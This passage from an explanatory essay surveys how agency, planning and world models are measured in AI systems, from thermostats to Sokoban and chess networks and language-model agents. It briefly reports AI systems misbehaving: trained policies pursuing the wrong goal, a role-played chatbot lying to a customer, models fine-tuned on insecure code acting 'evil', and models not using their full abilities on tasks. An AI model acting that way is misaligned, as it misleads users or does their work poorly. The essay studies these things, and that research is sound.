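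A* also does poorly on the third step of the test. Suppose a driver always takes the motorway, whatever route A* returns. The output then has no effect on the length of the journey, yet A* still returns a new route whenever the map changes. It has no input that could indicate that the driver is ignoring its routes. A* therefore responds to the road lengths on its map, but not in order to shorten journeys.

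The prompt for the language-model agent with calendar access might include a note that the "create" and "delete" commands have been swapped. If the agent then adds the train to Leeds by issuing "delete", it has adapted to a change in consequences without any change to its parameters. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to inform people about such changes in ordinary language, and the prompt informs the agent in the same way. A bare language model would also produce different text given this prompt, but without the surrounding program its text would have no effect on the calendar.

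An agent that adapts when told that the calendar's add and delete commands have been swapped is responding to a statement, which is not quite the same as responding to the change itself. If the statement were false, an agent that believed it would delete the user's appointments while trying to add new ones. An experimenter could set a harder test by swapping the commands without telling the agent. To pass, the agent would have to notice from the calendar's responses that the entry was missing, and then try something else.

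The gridworld policy therefore fails because its only input is the current cell, not because its parameters are frozen. It can't detect that someone has reversed its controls. A policy that also took in its previous steps could try to go north, detect that it had moved south, and adjust. Training that reversed the controls in only some runs could produce such a policy, which could then adapt after training had ended. This may be why Kenton and colleagues say only that trained policies fail "in general".

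| System | Recovers from a disturbance | Adapts to a change in consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, within the valley | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, if the heater is strong enough | No |
| A* | Only if someone runs it again | Yes, if the change is on its map |
| Frozen gridworld policy | Yes, from any cell | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes, if it checks its results | Yes, if it is told or notices |

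The thermostat and A* have no order here, since each has an ability that the other lacks unless someone intervenes.

### Which variables count as mechanisms?

In their later paper on MEG, MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers. In the MEG paper's corridor example, the mouse sees the cheese and goes toward it. If we model the cheese's position as a mechanism variable, the mouse changes its decision rule when the cheese moves, so the algorithm finds an agent. If we model the position as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, its rule is always "go toward the cheese", and the algorithm finds no agent. The mouse behaves the same way under both descriptions. The same difficulty arises with A*, whose map could be treated as an input or as part of the background.

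Before this criticism, Kenton and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels of "decision" and "utility" depend on which variables the observer includes, and they advised choosing variables with a clear way to measure and change them. That doesn't answer the criticism, but their example of repeated trials partly does, by tying the label to how long a change lasts. A change that persists across trials affects a mechanism, while a change within one trial affects an ordinary variable. But if someone moved the cheese before every trial, its position would be an ordinary variable. A mouse that saw the cheese and immediately turned toward it would then get no credit for responding to its position, even though a mouse that took fifty trials to learn about a lasting move would.

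MacDermott and colleagues also object that the verdict is binary. Their own measure is graded but depends on the environment, and they suggest that calculating it across deliberately changed environments might solve that problem.

The mouse on the ice shows how that could work, although they don't do this calculation. Suppose an experimenter uses all four combinations of ice and cheese in the table equally often, and the mouse knows which one it faces. A mouse that always goes right scores the maximum of 0.69 nats if the experimenter uses only the first combination. Across all four, going right is best only half the time, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its choices no better than chance, and it scores zero. A mouse that makes the best choice in three of the four scores 0.13 nats, and one that makes it in all four scores 0.69. Adaptation is then a matter of degree, and the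 score no longer depends on which variables are mechanisms, though it still depends on which changes the experimenter includes and how often each occurs.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Changing the environment can also reveal that a system's goal was never the one its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

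Throughout training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had predicted the same behaviour and earned the same reward. Moving the coin made the two goals predict different behaviour, while the controls still worked the same way. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Langosco and his co-authors distinguished goal misgeneralisation from a loss of ability, in which a policy in a new setting would bump into walls or fall into pits. They based their definition on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy's goal has misgeneralised if the policy earns little reward in the new setting but an agent description still fits its behaviour better than a device description does. A low reward is therefore not evidence that a policy has little agency. The CoinRun policy would score low on MEG if the observer's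 utility function valued only the coin, and much higher if it valued the end of the level.

The gridworld policy fails in a similar way if someone moves the exit: it goes to the corner where the exit used to be. But its table is a short and complete explanation of what it does. The CoinRun policy could handle levels it had never seen, so attributing a goal to it is more useful for predicting its behavior.

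*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, later reported this pattern in other systems. One policy had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When a new partner visited them in the wrong order, the policy kept following and collected penalties. Another policy learned to gather apples and also shields, which protected it from monsters. It kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, when only apples were useful.

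Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of a trained network that moved a mouse through mazes toward cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and by altering them they could partly control where the mouse went. This network was therefore more retargetable than a gridworld table, and an observer could find more than one goal in it.

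## Planning ahead and modelling the world

Unlike A*, the frozen gridworld policy keeps taking its old detour after the wall is removed, because it doesn't compute a route at run time. This suggests ranking systems by planning depth, the number of steps ahead a system evaluates possible actions before choosing one. To evaluate an action in advance, a system also needs a world model that predicts its effects.

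### One step or three

Suppose a program is at a fork in a small maze. A coin worth 2 points is one step to the west, followed by a dead end where the program can wait without losing points. A corridor leads east. The program loses 1 point on each of the first two steps along it, and the third step reaches an exit worth 10 points. The program adds up the points along every path of a fixed length and takes the first step of the path with the highest total.

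| Planning depth | Best total going west | Best total going east | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | West |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | West |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | East |

In this maze, searching deeper helps only when the depth goes from two steps to three. A two-step search does no better than a one-step search, and a twelve-step search does no better than a three-step one.

A one-step search would also go east if the program had an accurate estimate of the points still to come from each cell. The corridor's first cell would be worth 9 points, because the next step loses 1 and the exit earns 10. Stepping east into that cell also loses 1 point, so going east would total 8. Reinforcement learning often produces estimates like this. So an observer who sees the program turn east can't tell whether it searched three steps ahead or looked up an estimate.

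### Depth and the capacity to steer

Planning depth alone can't measure how much a system controls its environment. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without looking ahead, while A* searches many steps ahead but only returns a path.

A system can also steer effectively towards a goal without running a separate search, as AlphaGo's policy network does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) reports a similar result for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with search. Without search, the network proposes a move after a single pass through its layers and has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

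If agency is a capacity to steer, planning adds to it only indirectly, by widening the range of situations in which a system reaches its goal. Chess has too many positions to list in a table, but a search can handle positions that nobody prepared for.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. By this definition, A* and the chess program are optimisers, while the thermostat and the gridworld table are not. The definition doesn't require the output to affect anything, so A* qualifies even if nobody follows the routes it finds.

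Trained neural networks are harder to classify because nobody wrote their algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that is itself an optimiser. There were no known examples at the time.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in world model or search procedure. The paper counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

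To look for plans, the researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, a probe took 32 of these numbers and predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's movements. Probes that received only the board did far worse, so the information came from the network's own processing.

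The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the plan first sent a box along an obvious but blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving, its plans became more accurate. The weakest part of their case is the evidence that the network evaluates its plans, which Bush and colleagues describe as qualitative.

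The evidence that the network acts on its plans is stronger. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They altered the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and the box did in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

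Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network with the same design builds a plan. The network stores its plans in channels, each of which holds one number per square of the board. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The planning has roughly four parts:

1. The network marks directions on squares next to the boxes and targets.
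2. Learned weights extend these marks a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along a path, erasing it.
4. Where two paths compete for a box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold parts of paths and 37 that do not. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier turns, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Knowing which weights extended paths, they multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level despite having trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

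They conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser. The evidence for an internal search is good, but the network represents only part of its objective as a score. During training, each step lost the network 0.1 points, yet the numbers in the path channels don't reflect the length of a plan. The network tends to choose shorter paths because their two halves meet sooner. This preference therefore comes from how the search runs rather than from a stored penalty for length.

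This search helps with the kind of change that the gridworld table can't handle. Bush and colleagues give examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the network revises its plan, even though its parameters are frozen.

### Look-ahead in chess and in language

Jenner and colleagues looked for planning in Leela's network, which is larger and was built to win at chess rather than to study planning. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook's move has little reason to give up the knight.

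The network stores a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network represents the rook's move in advance, changing the numbers for h4 should make it less likely to play the knight move, even though the knight doesn't go to h4.

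Across the puzzles, changing the numbers in the tenth layer for the square of the future move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55. A probe could identify the player's second move in the sequence (the rook's move in the example) with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

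These results show look-ahead along a single line of play, in puzzles chosen because they probably require it. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, or general tendencies from training, can override look-ahead in determining the move.

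Writing a rhyming couplet poses a similar problem for a language model, because the second line has to lead up to a word that rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku selected possible rhymes before it began the line. Arghal and colleagues cite this among several studies in which models select later words before producing the ones in between, and they also decoded plans of several steps from a language-model agent in a gridworld. A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore plan beyond the next token. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku hold only for the prompts researchers examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

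### What the good regulator theorem proves

Planning requires a model that makes predictions, but researchers disagree about what counts as one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for simulators, video generators and many other systems, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. If every policy did contain one, a thermostat would have a world model too, since its rule for switching the heating on and off is a simple policy.

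People often cite a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to support this idea. The title of their 1970 paper states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, and a good one minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of how spread out its possible values are.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm. A cold room will reach 68 degrees with the heater on and 60 with it off, and a warm room will reach 76 or 68. A device that switches the heater on or off by coin toss produces three different temperatures, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. A thermostat that heats the cold room and leaves the warm one alone always produces 68 degrees, so the entropy is zero.

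Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state. In the example, that function turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Conant and Ashby call this a model because it pairs each state of the room with an action. But the function can be trivial. If leaving the heater on always produced 68 degrees, a switch stuck on would be an optimal regulator, and therefore a "model" of the room.

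The theorem doesn't show that a thermostat has any information about what its heater does. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead, it follows the same rule, and nothing inside it could be used to predict that the room will get colder.

### What a system must know to adapt

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about systems that adapt when their environment changes. They describe the environment with a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. One can use it to predict what will happen if someone changes a variable.

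Their theorem covers a system that makes a decision to maximise a known utility function. An experimenter can change any variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value, or can make such a change with a chosen probability. The system receives a description of the change but cannot retrain. If it makes the best decision after every such change, an observer can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model for every variable that affects the utility. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are those where the probabilities cancel out exactly.

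A simple case shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose someone always carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, and not otherwise. An experimenter announces that a machine will force it to rain with probability q, and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. If the person starts to carry the umbrella when q reaches 0.375, then

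0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5,

so p is 0.2. The experimenter has learned the natural chance of rain without asking about it or looking at the weather.

Real systems make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider decisions whose utility falls short of the best possible by up to some amount, called the regret. The observer can then recover an approximate causal model. For small regrets, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find decisions with low regret.

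This theorem is closely related to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A system that could adapt to every such change in the theorem's setting would need a causal model. A thermostat adapts to none of them, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a causal model.

The theorem requires success after changes to all the variables, including many changes that a system would never meet in practice, though Richens and Everitt expect a system that handles fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. Their proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The proof doesn't cover heating, because a heater changes the temperature of the room, but they expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment.

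### How the guarantee depends on the length of goals

A later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers systems whose actions change the world. The system receives a goal and a history of what has happened so far, and outputs an action. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the system, and any state can be reached from any other. The probability that a given action in one state leads to another never changes. A world model here means an estimate of these probabilities.

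A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen, then switching on the dishwasher, then returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals, n, is the goal's depth. This differs from planning depth because it describes the task, not how the system chooses its actions. The system may sometimes fail, provided its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

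An observer can recover a probability by giving the system a choice between two goals. Suppose a step north from a certain cell works 70% of the time, and the system must try it ten times. Its first action commits it either to the goal that at most r of the steps work or to the goal that more than r work. When r is 6, the first goal has a 35% chance of success, so a perfect system chooses the second. When r is 7, the first goal has a 62% chance, so the system switches to it. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

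More attempts give a more precise answer, but they also require longer goals. If the true probability is P, the observer's error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an action that works half the time, this gives the following maximum errors.

| Depth of goals (n) | System does as well as possible (δ = 0) | System does half as well as possible (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
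| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

At a depth of 3, the guarantee is useless, because a guess of 0.5 for any probability is never off by more than 0.5. But at a depth of 201, even a system that succeeds half as often as it could must have learned fairly accurate probabilities. It may still know little about rare events, because a small error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

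Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained systems failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the systems learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for short-sighted systems. If a system is perfect only at goals for the next step, its choices place no useful limit on the probabilities. The system has to identify the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. The same action can be the best choice in an environment where it works 90% of the time and in one where it works 30% of the time.

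Someone can give a thermostat different goals by turning its dial, but it meets each one by reacting to the current temperature. Neither its behaviour nor this theorem gives us reason to think it contains a world model. The gridworld policy reaches an exit many steps away, but it pursues only one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. A* accepts any destination on its map, and its world model is the map someone gives it.

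*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to systems that may choose some actions at random and may see only part of the state of the world. The extended result requires the system to do more than half as well as possible, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the two goals every time and the observer would learn nothing.

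Cifuentes acknowledges an oddity in the extension. In an environment where every state looks the same, the best way to pursue the goals in the proof is to choose one of the two at the start and then move at random. Random movement eventually reaches every state, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The system therefore needs accurate probabilities for its first choice but almost no skill at navigation. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and that a system whose goals concerned only what it could observe might not need to know the underlying world.

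### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem proves only that a system's policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses it to plan. A huge table with the right action for every goal and history would also encode one, just as Block's conversation machine could give sensible answers without working them out. The theorem therefore can't replace the experiments on Sokoban and chess networks, in which researchers changed the networks' internal plans and saw their actions change.

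Even so, the theorems give a way to grade what a system must know. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment. Suppose a light and a buzzer in a robot's room always come on together. The robot can reach any goal without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone disconnects the light, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the buzzer will still sound.

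A system that is perfect at next-step goals may need no world model. One that handles long and varied goals needs accurate probabilities, and one that also copes with changed environments needs to know what causes what. These requirements rank systems by what they know, though, and a system could know all of this without acting on anything.

| System | Looks ahead when it runs | World model |
|---|---|---|
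| Thermostat | No | None needed |
| A* | Yes, as far as the destination | The map it receives |
| Frozen gridworld policy | No | None needed for its one goal |
| Sokoban network | Yes, by extending paths | Partly learned in training |
| Language-model agent | In some tasks | Learned in training and supplemented by its prompt |

### Reading internal states as beliefs

The theorems infer a world model from a system's choices. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo instead examine how the system's internal states change. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which a system can't see the state of the world directly and receives only readings that depend on it. A system meets their criterion if someone can assign each of its internal states a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world,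 so that two conditions hold. After each reading, the belief assigned to the new internal state must be exactly the one Bayes' rule would give. The system's output must also always be the best action for its current belief, given the rewards in the decision problem.

One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. They interpret m as the probability that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If m is 0.5, it outputs action 2, after which the world will be in state 1 with probability 0.45. A reading of 1 has a probability of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. If the machine receives that reading, Bayes' rule gives

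(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine updates m with the formula 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which also gives 0.648, though the machine doesn't contain these probabilities. The two calculations agree for every state and reading, and the outputs are optimal for the beliefs, so the machine meets the criterion.

Biehl and Virgo's test requires a system's beliefs to be consistent but leaves out the actual environment, so a system with a mistaken model of the world can still be an agent. Connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner doesn't change whether it counts as an agent, because its internal workings stay the same. Under Richens and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the recovered probabilities have to be close to the true ones.

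The criterion is too easy to meet unless the decision problem is limited. An observer can invent a goal for any deterministic machine, as in the comparison of agents and devices. The observer can also invent beliefs for the machine by imagining a hidden world whose states exactly mirror the machine's own.

The criterion becomes very strict when the problem is fixed and realistic. If a thermostat's sensor is noisy, the best estimate of the temperature depends on many past readings, but one bit of memory can represent only two beliefs. A neural network could come much closer, but it would still fail if its updates only approximated Bayes' rule. In the example above, a machine that moved to 0.65 instead of 0.648 would no longer fit the interpretation. Measuring the size of such errors could make the criterion a matter of degree, but Biehl and Virgo do not extend it to approximate updating.

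## Language models: what the agent would be and how it pursues goals

Anyone measuring a language model's agency first has to decide which system to measure. The same trained network may be answering thousands of people at once, helping one find a train to Leeds and writing a villain's speech for another. The agent could be the network itself, the character that appears in one of these conversations, or the network together with its tools, memory and task.

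### The network and its characters

A bare language model has no obvious goal of its own. Given the moves of a chess game so far, a model that predicts text well will predict a weak next move if the players are beginners and a strong one if they are grandmasters. An observer who assumed that the model wanted to win would wrongly expect it to produce strong moves in the beginners' game.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay published under the name Janus, presented the model as something that can play a wide range of characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues took a similar approach in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). Describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play lets people use familiar psychological words without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. Shanahan and his colleagues apply this to apparent deception. If a chatbot playing a used-car dealer tells a customer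 that a car has had one owner, when its instructions list three, the dealer is lying, but it doesn't follow that the network aims to deceive anyone.

This picture may seem to leave no agent at all. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that the model is very unlike an individual agent and that the characters are short-lived. They describe a newer view that gives more weight to one character, the helpful assistant. Developers shape this assistant through further training and standing instructions, and by default the model then predicts what the assistant would do.

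Some evidence suggests that characters have a lasting basis inside the network. Models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, also behaved like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin explain this with persona vectors, directions in a network's internal numbers that correspond to character traits. If they are right, a character is more than a pattern in one transcript, and an observer can apply what they learn about it in one conversation to the next.

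### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of the further training is reinforcement learning. People or automatic checks score whole answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common version, the developer also penalises the model for moving far from its original predictions. The best possible result is then

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) exp(β r(answer)),

where P_old is the probability that the original text predictor gave the answer, r is the answer's score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the text predictor gives a common mistake a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer 0.1, and the scores are 0 and 1. At β = 0 nothing changes. At β = 4 the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.86.

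In Baker and his co-authors' model of goal inference, a β of zero meant random movement, but here it means text like what people write. As β rises, an observer who knows what the training rewarded can make predictions that they could not make from knowing human writing alone.

The reward can also depend on something outside the text. A developer can let a language-model agent work on a program for an hour and reward it only if the program passes its tests. The agent has to change the program to earn that reward, whereas a text predictor can succeed without affecting anything.

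Training may still produce a different goal from the intended one, as it did in CoinRun. Chai and Railton note that people set most of the end goals of current AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and plans. In this respect the language-model agent resembles A*, which finds a route to a destination it is given. Humans and other animals can also change their end goals.

### Where one agent ends and another begins

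Treating the model as the agent raises problems that treating a thermostat as one doesn't. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the agent because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts.

The hardware is also hard to treat as one agent, because a server in New York may process one part of a conversation and servers in Texas and California the next parts, while each also handles other people's conversations. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if a different model takes over halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two candidates that depend on the model's current persona.

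Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. Each token comes from a separate pass through the network, and he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network stores intermediate results for every earlier token and draws on them later. In Llama 3 70B, a language model with 80 layers, each layer has 8 connections to the stored results for each earlier token, and each connection carries 128 numbers. The prediction at token 101 therefore uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections.

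That is a lot of information, but the model could recompute all of it from the transcript. Deleting the stored results would slow the model down without changing what it predicts. Birch could therefore answer that the transcript and the weights account for the whole connection.

This dispute matters more for personal identity than for the capacity to steer. If a language-model agent finds that the cheapest train is full and looks for the next cheapest, the user's request is still guiding its actions, whether through stored numbers or through text.

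| Candidate | Where its goal would be | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Nowhere obvious | Only the next-token probabilities |
| Character in a dialogue | In the prompt and the effects of training | The conversation and the person in it |
| Language-model agent | In its task and the effects of training | Anything its tools can reach |

An agent with tools usually also behaves as the assistant character, so experiments often test both together.

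### Does a chatbot want anything?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address this question in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They start from interpretationism, a view close to Dennett's on which the test of whether something has beliefs and desires is whether attributing them to it successfully predicts its behavior.

Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole fails this test. For example, one user may ask it to argue for a tax and another to argue against the same tax, and no single attitude to the tax predicts both answers. The interpreter should look for something whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, but shouldn't divide the system too finely. If the interpreter treated every sentence as the work of a separate agent, they would have to invent each agent's goal after the fact.

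In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider the objection that a chatbot's behaviour varies too much across prompts to reveal any desires. One reply is that each session contains a separate agent, and another is that a single stable goal explains the varying behaviour. A desire to follow the prompt would predict both answers about the tax, just as including the user's request in the utility function let MEG handle the train booking. Goldstein and Levinstein reach only a tentative conclusion about whether the outputs are stable enough to count as promoting goals.

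Smolin and Wilder (2026) have since tested the half of interpretationism that concerns beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they asked whether one number can predict how a model will answer many differently worded questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three settings. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

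For each case, the model answered 16 questions. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Smolin and Wilder used the answers to one kind of question to infer a single number z, the model's degree of belief, and then used z to predict its answers to the other kind. For decisions where the instructions set a threshold τ, one version of their formula is

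logit P(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ),

where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), α is a general leaning toward or against acting, and β sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Suppose z is 0.5, α is 0 and the instructions are to act if the chance is above one third. The model will act 67% of the time if β is 1 and 97% of the time if β is 5.

The instructions sometimes expressed the same threshold in different ways. For example, a rational decision-maker should act when the probability of a case is above one third if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and should accept a bet at 2 to 1 when the chance of winning is above one third. For the most capable models, the predictions generally ordered cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate even for types of instruction and settings that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were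 much less predictable.

They also let a model reason for a while and then ran several separate copies from that point. The model's beliefs changed as it reasoned, so it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one running instance rather than to the model in general.

This is good evidence that capable models act coherently on something like a belief, but weaker evidence of agency, because the instructions supplied the payoffs. A medical calculator that computed one risk score and compared it with various thresholds would also pass.

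*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports less encouraging results for desires. When models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, they report consistent preferences. The experiment tested whether models would do better work to bring about the outcomes they had chosen. The quality of their work changed when a prompt urged effort, assigned a role or suggested that the task was harmful, but not when good work would supposedly lead to a preferred outcome.

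The experimenters conclude that choices between pairs are not evidence of values that motivate behaviour. But the models may have doubted that a better answer would save anyone. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality, so the models were probably not already working at their limit. If the result holds for newer models, researchers should infer a model's desires from what it works toward, not from the preferences it reports.

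Interpretationism also sets a low bar for having beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss cases where a language model invents a name and uses it to refer to something new. Beliefs and intentions would explain this, but copying would not, since a photocopier never refers to anything that its originals did not. They stress, however, that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, without requiring consciousness or intelligence. A chatbot could therefore have both and still be much closer to a thermostat than to a person.

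*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of other theories also count language-model agents as having beliefs and desires, including theories based on internal representations and theories based on dispositions to behave. Psychofunctionalism, which looks for an internal organisation like that of humans, may be an exception. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that language models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaningful speech requires.

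### How much of its ability does a model use?

A model that builds a bad tower may lack the skill to build a better one, or it may have the skill and not use it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues separate these by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

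GD = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

where R is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Random behaviour scores 0 and full use scores 1.

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model has to measure it with a noisy instrument whose typical error is 10% of the height. Averaging four measurements halves that error.

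With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 17.5 cm. Consider two hypothetical models. The first measures well enough to reach 17 cm but takes too few measurements and averages 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over a random pair out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75. The second measures so badly that it could reach only 16 cm, and it does, so it scores 1 even though its towers are lower.

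To estimate R_full, the researchers tested each model on each part of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A harder version also required it to build the towers. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The last version added the noisy measurements. Everitt and his co-authors ran each of eight models 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

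Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out what to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

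The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower and recorded how far each model rebuilt it. This suggests they were measuring a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the two-block task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities would allow.

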